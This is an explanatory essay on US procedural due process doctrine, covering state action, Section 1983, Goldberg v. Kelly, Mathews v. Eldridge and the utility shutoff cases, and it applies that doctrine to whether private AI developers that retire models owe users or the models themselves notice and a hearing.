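# Due process and the retirement of AI models by private developers

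## What due process requires and what retiring an AI model means

Procedural due process is the rule in United States constitutional law that a government must give a person fair notice and a fair hearing before taking that person's life, liberty or property. The Supreme Court has applied it to welfare payments, driving licences, school suspensions and the dismissal of public employees. AI companies withdraw older models every few months, and people who rely on those models have to switch to something else. Whether due process is relevant to such a withdrawal depends on what the rule requires, whom it binds, and what a company does when it retires a model.

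### The constitutional text

The phrase "due process of law" occurs twice in the Constitution. The Fifth Amendment, which binds the federal government, provides that no person shall "be deprived of life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". A Heritage Foundation essay on the clause begins its history with Magna Carta in 1215, but the Supreme Court did not decide a case on the phrase's meaning until 1856. The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, imposes the same duty on the states: "nor shall any State deprive any person of life, liberty, or property ...".

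Neither amendment defines the process it requires, so courts have had to. According to Eberle's *Procedural Due Process*, a study of decisions before the Fourteenth Amendment, "due process" already meant notice, an opportunity to be heard and a determination by someone neutral by 1868. These remain the core requirements. Before expelling a student for misconduct, for example, a state university must generally tell the student the charges, disclose the evidence and hear the student's side before an unbiased decision-maker.

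The same words also carry a second guarantee, which lawyers call substantive due process. It protects certain fundamental rights from the government whatever steps officials follow, according to *Fourteenth Amendment* (2022), a chapter of the Constitution Annotated, the official commentary on the Constitution. The procedural guarantee presupposes that the state may take a liberty or property interest for a good reason, and deals only with how the state does so (Goodpaster, *Procedural Due Process of Law, Civil (Update 2)*). A person who wins on procedure therefore gets a proper hearing, after which the government may well reach the same decision. If the rule did bind an AI company, it might require the company to give notice, listen to objections and let somebody without a stake decide, but it would not require the company to keep a model running.

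### The order of the questions

A court deciding a due process claim must determine whether the challenged decision is attributable to the government, whether the claimant has lost a protected interest, and what process was due.

Lawyers call the requirement of government conduct *state action*. In the words of the Supreme Court, the Fourteenth Amendment "erects no shield against merely private conduct, however discriminatory or wrongful". The same requirement applies when the federal government is the alleged wrongdoer. It applies to most of the Constitution's guarantees of individual rights, although the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on slavery binds private people directly. Because of the state action requirement, a public university that expels a student must satisfy the Due Process Clause, while a private university generally need not, as the Congressional Research Service's *Due Process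 and Public University Disciplinary Procedures* (2025) explains. This is true even if the two students did the same thing and suffered the same loss.

This can seem arbitrary to the expelled student. The Court has defended the limit by saying it "preserves an area of individual freedom" from federal law and federal judges. Huhn argues in the *Hofstra Law Review* that the doctrine protects the people's right to decide through legislation what kind of society they want. Under either argument, a legislature can still require private companies to give notice and a hearing. Courts sometimes treat a private party's act as the government's own, for instance when officials compelled it or took part in it, but the tests are hard to meet.

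The claimant must also have lost something that the clause covers. Liberty includes freedom from confinement and much else. Property used to mean chiefly land and goods, but since the 1960s and 1970s the Court has extended it to entitlements, where a law or government policy gives someone a reasonable expectation that a benefit will continue. These entitlements come from sources other than the Constitution, often state law, and the wording of that law matters a great deal. In 1976 the Court denied a hearing to a prisoner whom officials had moved to a much less favourable prison, because state law let them move him for any reason or none. When officials need no reason, a hearing may have no facts to establish. Four years later the Court required fair procedures for a prisoner facing transfer to a mental hospital, in part because the state's statute allowed the transfer only after a doctor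 or psychologist had found him mentally ill.

A court asks what process was due only after this, and the answer depends on the setting. In civil matters, courts weigh the private interest, the risk of a mistaken decision and the probable value of further safeguards, and the government's interest. This is the *Mathews* test, from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A more severe loss generally calls for more formal procedure. A public school that suspends pupils for ten days or fewer need only tell them the charge, explain the evidence if they deny it, and let them give their account, but expulsion may require more.

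A due process claim fails if there was no state action or no protected interest, however badly the decision-maker behaved. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), staff dismissed by a private school alleged that it had fired them for what they had said and without due process. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote that if the school's action was not state action, "our inquiry ends". It found no state action, so it did not rule on whether the dismissals were fair.

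Courts do not always take these two threshold questions in the same order. The Medical Futility Blog's *Legal Status of the Texas Advance Directives Act* (2020) describes a 2020 case about life support for a child in which a Texas appeals court identified the rights at stake before it turned to state action. The order does not matter to a claimant, who must succeed on both. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Manufacturers Mutual Insurance Company v. Sullivan* (1999), injured employees failed on both because the private insurers who had withheld payment for disputed treatment were not state actors, and the employees had lost no property within the meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment. A judge could therefore dismiss a suit against a private AI company without considering how much notice the company had given.

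### Suing under Section 1983

The Fourteenth Amendment sets out rights, but other law provides the means to sue over them. Plaintiffs usually sue state and local officials under Section 1983 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code, which Congress enacted using its power to enforce the amendment. The handout *42 U.S.C. § 1983* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Rhode Island, breaks the statute's long first sentence into the elements that a lawyer has to check.

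- The defendant must be a "person" who acted "under color of any statute, ordinance, regulation, custom, or usage" of a state, a territory or the District of Columbia.
- The defendant must have subjected the claimant, or caused the claimant to be subjected, to the loss of a right "secured by the Constitution and laws".
- The claimant must be a citizen or some "other person within the jurisdiction" of the United States.
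- The claimant may then seek money damages, or an order such as an injunction. The statute restricts injunctions against judges for what they do as judges.

Section 1983 lets people enforce existing rights but creates no new ones. Because it concerns state rather than federal authority, a person with a grievance against a federal agency needs another way into court.

The requirement in Section 1983 that a defendant act "under color of" law is generally no looser than the state action requirement. In *Rendell-Baker*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated its earlier statement that courts treat the two phrases as the same thing in Section 1983 cases, and in *Sullivan* it added that the two requirements converge when the claimant relies on the Fourteenth Amendment. The insurers in *Sullivan* had withheld payment under a state statute that let them do so, but this was not enough because the decision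 to withhold was their own. A company whose conduct is not state action therefore cannot be liable under Section 1983 for violating the Due Process Clause.

### Procedural duties from other sources

Private bodies do owe people fair procedures in some circumstances, but the duty has to come from somewhere other than the Due Process Clause.

Legislation is the most obvious source of procedural duties for private organizations. The staff in *Rendell-Baker* had not sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act or the National Labor Relations Act, and the Court remarked that both statutes govern private employers. Those two laws mainly restrict the grounds on which an employer may act, but Title IX, which forbids sex discrimination in federally funded education, has also led to procedural requirements. Under the Department of Education's regulations, universities that take federal money, including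 private ones, must follow set steps when they respond to formal complaints of sexual harassment, and must apply the same standard of evidence to complaints against students as to complaints against staff. Duties of notice and hearing that a legislature creates are called statutory due process. They apply only as far as the legislation provides, and a later legislature can repeal them.

Courts in some American states have also held, without relying on a statute, that certain private bodies with power over a person's livelihood must give notice and a chance to respond before they exclude someone. This duty is usually called *fair procedure*. It is part of each state's common law, so it varies by state, and a state legislature can generally narrow or abolish it. Constitutional due process is harder to remove and applies nationwide, but the claimant must first show that the government is responsible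 for the action.

A company may also promise to follow certain steps. AI developers' schedules for withdrawing models consist largely of such promises, and whether users can enforce them is mostly a question of contract law.

### What a company does when it retires a model

A model of the kind that runs a chatbot is physically a very large collection of stored numbers, called weights, which the developer produces by training the model on text and other data. To offer the model to the public, the developer loads copies of the weights onto servers. People then send it requests through a chat application or through an application programming interface (API), which other companies use to build the model into their own software. Each model on offer takes up computing capacity, and that is the main reason developers withdraw old ones. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives this reason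 in *Model deprecations*, its public schedule of withdrawals.

Anthropic sorts its models into four states. An active model has the company's full support. A legacy model receives no more updates. A deprecated model still works, but the company recommends against using it, names a replacement and sets a retirement date. Requests to a retired model fail. Deprecation therefore serves as notice of retirement, although other developers use these terms more loosely.

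Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Claude Opus 4 had 62 days, from 14 April to 15 June 2026, and Claude 2 had six months in 2025. The company posts each retirement on its schedule and emails customers who have active deployments of the model on its API. The 60-day minimum is the company's own commitment, and the schedule contains no procedure for customers to contest the decision, so in due process terms they get notice but no hearing.

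Retirement is also not necessarily final. Amazon's and Google's cloud services offer some Claude models on schedules those companies set themselves, so a model may disappear from Anthropic's own service on one date and from a partner's on another. Retirement also leaves the weights intact, and they can be stored indefinitely. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

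Deleting a model's weights is a separate act from retiring it. If no other copy exists, nobody can run the model again, and repeating the training would in practice produce somewhat different weights. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so other people can keep running the model after the developer retires it or even deletes its own copy.

A model is also distinct from its instances, each of which is a single run of the model on one conversation or task. The same weights may serve thousands of conversations at once, and those conversations do not ordinarily alter them. Information carries over from one conversation to another only if the surrounding software stores it and supplies it again later. Instances begin and end all day while a model is in full service. Retirement prevents new ones from starting for as long as it lasts, and deleting the last copy of the weights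 prevents them permanently.

If a case ever reached that question, these distinctions would affect how much process a court might require, because the severity of the loss is an important factor. A withdrawal that the developer can later reverse is a smaller loss than destruction of the model, though how much smaller depends on who is complaining.

### Users and the model as claimants

Anthropic lists several harms from retiring a model. Users who value the model must migrate to a new one, and researchers lose access to a model they need for continuing or comparative studies. The company also cites risks to "model welfare", meaning the possibility that a model has interests of its own that deserve moral consideration. Anthropic concedes no legal claim by stating these concerns, but they point to two possible claimants, the people who use a model and the model itself.

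Users are easier to fit into existing law. The Fourteenth Amendment protects human beings regardless of citizenship, and it protects the property of corporations, so a business that has built its software on a model also counts. Users face the same difficulties as any customer of a private company. The company is not the government, and access to a service that the company may be free to withdraw may not be property.

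The model would face both difficulties and a more basic one, because due process protects a "person", and courts have so far applied that word to human beings and, for some purposes, to organisations such as corporations. It is also hard to say which protected interest a retired model would have lost. A model owns no property, and although loss of life may be the natural comparison, a court would have little precedent for it. The Constitution Annotated notes that there has been no significant litigation over the scope of the life interest.

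Another question is what the claimant would be. If it is the weights, retirement that preserves them takes away much less than deletion would. If it is a single instance, the same complaint applies equally to the end of any ordinary conversation. Users, by contrast, lose the use of the model on the retirement date, and they have no particular interest in stored weights unless the company means to offer the model again.

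## Cutting off public benefits: Goldberg v. Kelly and Mathews v. Eldridge

People who receive public benefits can easily meet the threshold requirements of state action and a protected interest, because a government agency decides whether to pay them and a statute entitles them to the money for as long as they qualify. In two cases in the 1970s, the government conceded that due process applied, so the Supreme Court had to decide how much process was due and when. It required a hearing before welfare payments stopped but allowed the hearing for disability benefits to come afterwards.

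### Welfare payments in New York

Justice Brennan wrote the majority opinion in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a suit by New York City residents whose welfare payments had been stopped, or were about to be, without notice or a hearing. Some disputes were about facts. Officials had ended Juan DeJesus's payments because he refused counselling and rehabilitation for drug addiction, but he maintained that he did not use drugs. Other disputes were about how a rule applied. Altagracia Guzman stood to lose her payments for not helping the city sue her estranged husband, and she argued that the city's policy did not cover her situation.

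After the residents sued, the city adopted a procedure. A caseworker who doubted that someone still qualified had to discuss it with the recipient before putting the case to a supervisor. If the supervisor agreed, the recipient got a letter with the reasons and had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file. The recipient could send that official a written statement but could not appear in person. If the official confirmed the decision, payments stopped at once. Only then could the recipient have a "fair hearing" before an independent state officer. Recipients could give evidence and question witnesses at the hearing, and those who won got the missed payments back. State rules required the hearing within ten working days and a decision within twelve more, but counsel conceded at oral argument that officials did not keep to those limits.

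Brennan held that the hearing came too late. Stopping welfare during the dispute, he wrote, may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits", and someone who has to find food and rent is badly placed to fight a bureaucracy. The city argued that stopping payments promptly saved public money, and that hearings beforehand would be largely wasted because most people accepted the decision anyway. Brennan agreed that earlier hearings would cost money and that the city would probably never recover what it paid to people who turned out not to qualify, but he thought prompt hearings and better use of staff could limit the cost. He also considered the government's own interest in paying eligible people without interruption, so part of the public interest favored the recipients.

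Before it stops welfare payments, an agency must therefore provide:

- timely notice that sets out the reasons in detail;
- a chance for the recipient to present arguments and evidence orally, and to confront adverse witnesses;
- permission to bring a lawyer;
- an impartial decision-maker, who may have had some earlier involvement in the case but took no part in the decision under review;
- a decision that rests only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing;
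- a statement of the reasons and of the evidence behind them.

The hearing does not have to resemble a trial. Brennan did not require a complete record, a full written opinion or any particular order of proof, because the later "fair hearing" would provide a thorough review. Under *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the city also did not have to provide a lawyer, but it had to let the recipient hire one.

Brennan gave practical reasons for requiring that recipients be allowed to speak in person. Many could not write well enough to argue their case on paper, and a recipient who sends a letter cannot respond to whatever the official turns out to care about. The caseworker could not safely speak for recipients, having usually gathered the facts against them. Brennan considered written statements "wholly unsatisfactory" where the question is whether somebody is telling the truth. He limited this reasoning to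 disputes over facts, or over how a rule applies to particular facts, and left open what due process requires where the facts are not in dispute.

Three justices dissented. Hugo Black thought it strained belief to call a promise of charity the recipient's property when the government denied that the recipient qualified. He also predicted that if officials could not take anyone off the rolls without a long procedure, they would investigate exhaustively before adding anyone, and destitute people would wait longer for their first payment. Black expected the majority's reasoning to lead to free lawyers and full judicial review before any cut-off. About forty years later, *Gideon Meets Goldberg*, an article in the Touro Law Review, still argued for a right to counsel in welfare hearings, so his prediction about free lawyers had not come true.

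### Disability benefits and the three factors

Eldridge, the claimant in the later case, had received Social Security disability benefits since 1968, originally for chronic anxiety and back strain. Justice Powell (1976) described in *Mathews v. Eldridge* how the benefits ended. In March 1972 the state agency monitoring Eldridge's condition sent him a questionnaire. He answered that he was no better and named the doctors who had treated him. After obtaining reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, the agency wrote that it had provisionally concluded that his disability ended in May. The letter gave the reasons and offered him time to send more evidence. Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine rather than a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence to show he was disabled. The agency confirmed its conclusion, the Social Security Administration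 accepted it, and his payments stopped after July.

Everything up to that point happened on paper. A doctor and a trained lay assessor examined each case, and where the medical evidence conflicted they could send the claimant to an independent physician. The claimant received a summary of the evidence and could respond in writing. His representative could read the whole file, but the claimant could not read the medical reports in it himself, a restriction that Powell called "curious".

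The oral hearing came after the cut-off. A claimant first had to ask the state agency to reconsider, where different staff usually reviewed the decision. He could then have a hearing before an administrative law judge, a federal official who decides disputes within an agency, and after that seek review from an appeals council and eventually a court. If he won at any stage, he received all the benefits he had missed. The government conceded that the hearing stage alone took ten to eleven months, so a claimant waited more than a year between his last payment and a decision after a hearing.

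Eldridge skipped all this and sued, relying on *Goldberg*, and two lower courts agreed that he should have had a hearing before his benefits ended. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to two. Powell weighed the three factors that now make up the *Mathews* test, counting the money and administrative effort extra procedure would take as part of the government's interest.

**The private interest.** A successful claimant got back pay, so the interest was in uninterrupted payments during the dispute. Powell thought an interruption usually hurt disabled workers less than people on welfare, because eligibility for disability benefits does not depend on need. A disabled worker might have savings, a pension, a spouse's wages or, failing those, other public assistance. He admitted that this difference can be overstated. By definition a disabled worker cannot easily find another job, and statistics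 before the Court put the median liquid assets of disabled workers' families at $940 in 1965.

**The risk of error.** A decision to end welfare can depend on many kinds of information, including whether a witness is honest. Powell reasoned that disability decisions depend mostly on reports from doctors who have examined the person, often backed by X-rays or laboratory results, and that doctors can explain their findings in writing. Claimants could see from the questionnaire what information mattered, and could use the summary of evidence to answer the agency's reasoning. An oral hearing would therefore catch fewer mistakes than in a welfare case.

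The reversal figures were the best argument for Eldridge's side on this point, but the parties disagreed about which figure counted. Groups supporting him pointed out that 58.6 percent of the reconsideration decisions that claimants appealed were reversed. Powell preferred the rate for all denials, of which officials eventually reversed 12.2 percent. About three quarters of those reversals came at reconsideration, which took a median of two months, leaving 3.3 percent of denials that were overturned only after the long wait. He added that claimants could submit new evidence at every stage, and that 30 to 40 percent of the appealed cases in one year had involved a fresh medical examination, so a reversal did not necessarily mean that the first decision had been wrong on the evidence then available.

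These percentages measure different things. The highest suggests that the paper procedure did badly in the cases that claimants fought to the end, but claimants who appeal are likely to have the strongest cases. The lowest is closer to what a hearing before every cut-off might have prevented, but it counts every unappealed decision as correct, including any wrongful cut-off that a sick and discouraged person did not contest. Powell called such statistics relevant but "not controlling".

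Powell also weighed the government's interest in avoiding extra expense. If benefits continued until the hearing, nearly everyone would ask for one. The government would then pay for the extra hearings and for benefits to people who had recovered, most of which it would never get back. Powell had no reliable figure for the cost and said only that it "would not be insubstantial". He added that, because a welfare programme has a limited budget, the money for procedure may come out of benefits for deserving recipients. He also thought that when the officials Congress had put in charge judged in good faith that their procedures were fair, courts should give that judgment substantial weight, especially as claimants could have a full hearing later.

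Brennan, joined by Thurgood Marshall, dissented. He dismissed the idea that Eldridge would suffer only a limited loss as speculation. After the payments stopped, a lender had foreclosed on the family's home, creditors had repossessed the furniture, and Eldridge, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed. Powell's majority opinion, however, designed the rule around typical cases and expressly not around rare exceptions, so a claimant with an unusually severe loss gets the procedure suited to a typical claimant.

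### Costs and benefits in numbers

Powell's three factors had no common unit. Judge Posner (1997) tried to supply one in *Van Harken v. City of Chicago*. Chicago had moved disputes over parking tickets from the criminal courts to part-time hearing officers, who treated the ticket as the police officer's evidence. Drivers argued that due process entitled them to cross-examine the police officer who wrote the ticket.

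Posner, writing for a federal appeals court, estimated the cost of requiring officers to attend hearings. The city issued four million tickets a year, and about 67,000 drivers contested theirs in person. He supposed that the requirement would double the number of hearings, because drivers would hope that the officer failed to turn up, and that officers would attend half of them and lose two hours' work each time. That came to 134,000 hours a year, or 67 full-time officers. To estimate the benefit, he took an average fine of $55 and assumed that the officer's presence would cut the rate of mistaken findings from 5 percent to 2.5 percent. The saving per driver was $1.38 ($55 × 0.025), which he called trivial. On those figures the requirement would be worthwhile only if an hour of police time cost the city less than about 69 cents.

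He did not write out a formula, but the comparison amounts to one. A safeguard is due when

(P₀ − P₁) × V > C

where P₀ is the chance of a mistaken decision without the safeguard, P₁ is the chance with it, V is the loss that a mistake causes, and C is the cost of the safeguard in each case. V belongs to the private interest and C to the government's. Since a later hearing can put some mistakes right, V is the harm that remains after the correction, which for Eldridge was the harm of living without the payments for a year or more.

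An example with invented numbers shows how the outcome can change. Suppose a paper review wrongly ends benefits in 6 percent of cases, and holding a hearing first would cost $400 a case, including benefits the agency pays in the meantime to people who turn out not to qualify.

| Invented case | Error rate with a prior hearing | Harm from a mistake | Expected harm prevented | Is a prior hearing due? |
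|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient with savings and a working spouse | 2% | $3,000 | 0.04 × $3,000 = $120 | No |
| Recipient with no other income, who would lose her home | 2% | $20,000 | 0.04 × $20,000 = $800 | Yes |
| Same recipient, but the decision rests on medical tests | 5% | $20,000 | 0.01 × $20,000 = $200 | No |

A hearing that prevents four errors in every hundred cases is justified once a mistake does more than $10,000 of harm. The recipient who would lose her home is in roughly the position of the welfare claimants in *Goldberg*. Eldridge lost because the majority thought that a mistake did less harm to disability claimants than to welfare claimants, and that a hearing would prevent fewer mistakes in their cases.

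Posner conceded that his calculation was inexact, "to say the least". He had assumed both the error rate and the effect of cross-examination, and a judge who assumed higher values could reach a different result in a closer case. The formula mainly requires a court to state its assumptions. It also requires a standard, such as disability or financial need, for judging whether a decision is mistaken. P₀ has no clear meaning where officials need no reason for their decision, as in the prison transfer case of 1976, and the same could be true when people lose access to an AI model.

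Posner doubted that the right to confront witnesses recognised in *Goldberg* had "much life left" after *Mathews*. NCLEJ, the legal organisation that argued *Goldberg*, still cites it as good law, but has written that the outlook of many courts has changed profoundly since Brennan's opinion.

### Dignity and participation

By Posner's calculation, a hearing that never changes a result is worth nothing. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in 1976, the year of the *Mathews* decision, that the Court had weighed accuracy against cost and ignored other reasons for hearing people out. One is dignity, which requires officials to give a person reasons for what they do to her. Another is participation, since people have a claim to some part in decisions about their own lives. On this view, a recipient the agency never consulted has a complaint even if it was right to stop her payments.

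The Court's own opinions give the objection some support. Powell himself quoted an earlier description of the right to a hearing before a grievous loss as "a principle basic to our society". In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), the Court held that pupils suspended from school without a proper hearing could recover damages of up to one dollar for the denial of procedure even if the suspensions were justified. That makes sense only if the hearing had some value apart from its effect on the outcome.

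Brennan's opinion in *Goldberg* gives less support than one might expect to the idea that hearings protect dignity. He cited the nation's commitment to the "dignity and well-being" of everyone within its borders as a reason for providing welfare, and for providing it without interruption. His arguments for letting recipients speak in person were mostly about getting the facts right.

Defenders of the balance can reply that it governs only how much procedure a person gets beyond a minimum, and when. Powell described the essence of due process as notice of the case against a person and an "opportunity to meet it", and Eldridge had both before his payments stopped. That minimum covers much of what the dignity objection would require. Defenders can also reply that dignity can't be measured and sets no limit on how much procedure is due. A court relying on it would have to decide, by its own sense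 of decency, whether respect requires a letter, a meeting or a trial, and Black had already complained in 1970 that the majority was doing just that.

The reply works better for notice and a chance to answer than for the form of the hearing. Someone may care a great deal about speaking to the person who decides, whether or not it improves the decision, and the formula leaves that out unless the court includes it in V. Posner acknowledged that not every scholar or judge liked the cost-benefit approach, but he applied it because the Supreme Court had prescribed it.

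### Notice

A chance to respond is useless to people who do not know that a decision is pending. The leading case on notice, *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.* (1950), concerned a New York bank that had pooled many small trusts into one fund. The bank asked a court to approve its accounts, and approval would end the beneficiaries' right to sue it for mismanaging the money. The bank notified them only through a local newspaper advertisement that did not name them.

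The Supreme Court held that notice must be "reasonably calculated, under all the circumstances" to tell the affected people about the proceeding and let them object. The advertisement was enough for beneficiaries whom the bank could not trace with reasonable effort, but not for those whose addresses it had on its books, because it could easily have written to them. The Court did not require every letter to arrive, because the beneficiaries had the same interest in honest management and those who received a letter could be expected to protect those who did not. Although the bank was a private company, due process applied because a court order was going to extinguish the beneficiaries' claims.

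A notice must contain what the recipient needs in order to answer it. New York's letter gave the factual and legal grounds for stopping welfare, and a caseworker discussed them with the recipient beforehand. Brennan accepted that combination. He did not consider seven days' notice too short in itself, though he allowed that some cases would need longer. The agency wrote to Eldridge while its conclusion was still provisional, so his reply could have changed the outcome. A notice that only announces a final decision lets people prepare for the loss but not prevent it.

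### Before or after the loss

In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the Court took a middle course for public employees, between the full hearing beforehand required in *Goldberg* and the later hearing allowed in *Mathews*. Justice White recounted that the Cleveland school board hired James Loudermill as a security guard in 1979, after he stated on his application that he had no felony conviction. The board later found one and dismissed him for dishonesty without giving him a chance to respond. He said he had believed the offence was a misdemeanour. Ohio law let the board dismiss him only for cause and gave him a hearing after the dismissal. Nineteen other states had similar laws, Education Week (1985) reported.

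The board argued that the same statute created both Loudermill's job security and the procedure for removing it, so he had to accept both. The Court rejected this. State law determines whether someone has a property interest, but the Constitution determines what process they must receive before losing it. Otherwise a legislature could grant an entitlement and provide almost no procedure for taking it away.

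Loudermill should have had notice of the charges, an explanation of the evidence and a chance to give his side, orally or in writing, before the board dismissed him. The Supreme Court described this as "an initial check against mistaken decisions", a test of whether there were reasonable grounds to believe the charges. The earlier hearing could be brief because a fuller one would follow. Loudermill also complained that the later proceedings took about nine months, but the Court found no separate violation, partly because the delay came from the thoroughness of the procedure.

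White wrote that an early hearing matters even when the facts are clear, because it may still be unclear whether dismissal is the right response, and the employee's best chance to persuade the employer to use its discretion is before the dismissal takes effect. Afterwards the employer has a decision to defend. The inequality captures the value of that chance poorly, because an employer who could lawfully have chosen either way has made no error that a reviewer could count.

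### A neutral decision-maker

Notice and a hearing achieve little if the person deciding the case stands to gain from one result. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), a village mayor tried people for Prohibition offences and received a fee out of the costs only when he convicted, $12 in Tumey's case. The Court overturned the conviction because this arrangement would tempt an average person in the mayor's position not to weigh the case fairly. It did not require proof that the mayor had given in to the temptation.

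A financial stake can also disqualify a decision-maker who does not personally receive the money. Posner discussed a later case from another Ohio village, Monroeville, where the mayor's court brought in between a third and a half of the village's revenue. The mayor kept none of it, but he was responsible for the budget, and the Supreme Court held that he could not act as judge. Chicago's hearing officers had a weaker financial stake, since the city paid them $35 an hour whatever they decided and set no quota of fines. The city's Director of Revenue could dismiss them at will, and the drivers argued that this would make them severe. Posner thought the pressure was too slight to disqualify them, and noted that elected judges face more of it from voters who want them to be tough on crime.

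Prior involvement in a case raises a different concern, that the official may already have made up his mind. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a Wisconsin medical board investigated a doctor and then proposed to decide whether to suspend his licence. The Court allowed this. It presumed that people who decide such cases are honest, and held that combining investigation with decision does not by itself rebut that presumption. A challenger has to show something specific, such as a personal stake or evidence that the official has prejudged the case.

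In *Schweiker v. McClure* (1982), the Supreme Court applied the presumption to decision-makers whom private companies had chosen. Part B of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, covers doctors' fees and similar costs. The government hired private insurers, known as carriers, to handle the claims, which numbered 158 million in 1980. When a carrier refused a claim, another employee of the carrier reviewed the papers. If at least $100 was still in dispute, the claimant could have an oral hearing before an officer whom the carrier selected, with no further appeal. William McClure lost part of his claim for an air ambulance at such a hearing. The officer accepted that he had needed one but found that it could have taken him to a hospital closer to home.

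A trial court held the system unconstitutional. It pointed out that the carrier had refused each claim twice before the hearing, that the officers' income depended on how often the carrier called on them, and that five of the seven past and present hearing officers at Blue Shield of California were its current or former employees. The Supreme Court reversed unanimously, reasoning that an officer's ties to the carrier matter only if the carrier itself has something to gain. It found no evidence that the carrier did. The federal government funded both the claims and the hearing officers' pay, and the carriers' contracts required them to follow federal standards. The claimants suggested that loyalty or pressure would make officers reluctant to contradict the carrier, but they had the burden of proof and offered no evidence for this.

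The claimants also argued that the *Mathews* balance entitled them to a further hearing before a government judge. The Court was willing to assume that the payments mattered a good deal to them and that the extra hearings would not be unduly expensive. Their argument failed because they had not shown that another hearing would reduce the risk of error. Hearing officers had reversed the carriers, wholly or partly, in 42 to 51 percent of the cases that reached them. This could mean either that the carriers' first decisions were poor or that the officers were willing to disagree with them. The Court also held that due process did not require the officers to be lawyers. It had information about nine of them, including two retired administrative law judges and five people with long experience in medicine or medical insurance.

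The decision shows that a private company may run the hearing, even over a dispute about its own earlier decision, so long as it has no money at stake. It is a weaker precedent for a company that bears the cost when the claimant wins, because that company has the kind of financial interest that the Court looked for and did not find. A related question arises in Texas, where a hospital whose doctors want to withdraw life support chooses the committee that reviews their decision.

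## Cutting off electricity: when a private company counts as the state

Nobody in the benefits cases disputed that the Due Process Clause applied, because government agencies had stopped the payments. But in the United States, some electricity suppliers are private companies and others are city departments. A household loses its power either way, but the Supreme Court reached different results in two cases in the 1970s. It ruled against a private company's customer because the company was private, and it ruled that a city utility's customers had a right to be told how to dispute a bill.

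### Catherine Jackson and Metropolitan Edison

Metropolitan Edison, a private company, held a state certificate to supply electricity in and around York, Pennsylvania. It closed Catherine Jackson's account in September 1970, claiming that she had not paid. Service resumed under an account in the name of James Dodson, who lived in the same house. Dodson left in August 1971 and nobody paid after that, although Jackson said that no bills had arrived. On 6 October employees came to ask where Dodson was. The next day another employee told Jackson that someone had tampered with the meter. She denied knowing about it and asked the company to move the account to Robert Jackson, who was later identified as her twelve-year-old son. On 11 October the company disconnected the house without further notice.

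Jackson sued under Section 1983, arguing that state law entitled her to reasonably continuous service, so the company owed her notice, a hearing and a chance to pay before cutting her off. The trial court dismissed the suit for lack of state action. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three in *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Company* (1974), with Justice Rehnquist writing for the majority.

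Rehnquist required a "sufficiently close nexus" between the state and the particular act Jackson complained of, not just general ties between the state and the company. Pennsylvania regulated the company in detail, but regulation does not by itself turn a company's acts into the state's. Rehnquist doubted that the state had ever granted the company a monopoly, and he saw no connection between any monopoly and how the company treated people behind on their bills. Supplying electricity was essential, but it was not one of the powers "traditionally exclusively reserved to the State", and Pennsylvania law placed the duty to supply it on the utilities rather than on the state. Rehnquist noted that doctors, lawyers and a grocer selling milk also work in regulated businesses on which people depend.

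Jackson's most specific argument concerned the company's tariff, the document that sets out its prices and terms. The tariff allowed the company to disconnect customers for non-payment after reasonable notice, and the state utility commission had let it take effect after the company filed it. Rehnquist answered that the commission had never held a hearing on that term or otherwise examined it. State law permitted Metropolitan Edison to disconnect customers this way but did not require it to.

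### Marshall's dissent

Three justices dissented. Brennan thought the case unsuitable for a ruling and did not reach the state action question, but Douglas and Marshall addressed it. Marshall agreed that the case was poorly suited to deciding the question, but because the majority had ruled anyway, he explained at length why he thought its decision was wrong.

Marshall's main objection was to the majority's method. In *Burton v. Wilmington Parking Authority* (1961), a private restaurant that leased space in a publicly owned car park refused to serve a Black customer, and the Court found state action by "sifting facts and weighing circumstances" as a whole. Marshall identified three facts that earlier decisions had treated as important: a state-approved monopoly, extensive cooperation between the state and the company, and a distinctly public service. All three were present in Jackson's case,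 but the majority found each insufficient on its own and did not consider them together. The constitutional scholar Kenneth Karst concluded in an encyclopedia entry, *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Co. 419 U.S. 345 (1974)*, that the Court had implicitly abandoned *Burton*'s approach.

Marshall accepted that there are good reasons to exempt many private institutions from constitutional rules. A private school may offer something that public schools cannot, and private institutions may need procedures that suit their own circumstances. He thought those reasons did not apply when the company was "the only electric company in town".

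Marshall also objected that, under the majority's reasoning, the Constitution would not stop Metropolitan Edison from refusing to supply Black households or people on welfare. He could not believe that the Court would accept this. Federal statutes separately forbid racial discrimination in private contracts, which answers part of his objection. They do not protect people on welfare as such, so for them the objection stands unless a legislature or regulator acts.

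### The Crafts and Memphis's city utility

Willie and Mary Craft moved into a house in Memphis, Tennessee, in October 1972. It had once been a duplex and still had two sets of gas and electricity meters. In 1973 the Crafts began to receive two bills a month. They hired a contractor to combine the meters, but he did the work badly, and the second bill kept coming until January 1974. During that time the city-owned Memphis Light, Gas and Water Division cut off their service five times. Mary Craft missed work several times to go to its offices, but nobody there gave her a satisfactory explanation or told her where else she could take the dispute. The "final notice" on each bill stated when service would end but not how to challenge the charge.

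In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), Justice Powell wrote for six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court that the Crafts had a property interest in their utility service, which the Due Process Clause protected. Tennessee law let a utility stop service only for good cause, and a customer who genuinely disputed part of a bill could withhold that part. This gave the Crafts a legitimate claim of entitlement to service. The result would have been different if state law had let the utility end service at will. A customer whose contract allows an AI developer to withdraw a model for any reason would have the same difficulty showing a property interest, even if a government owned the developer.

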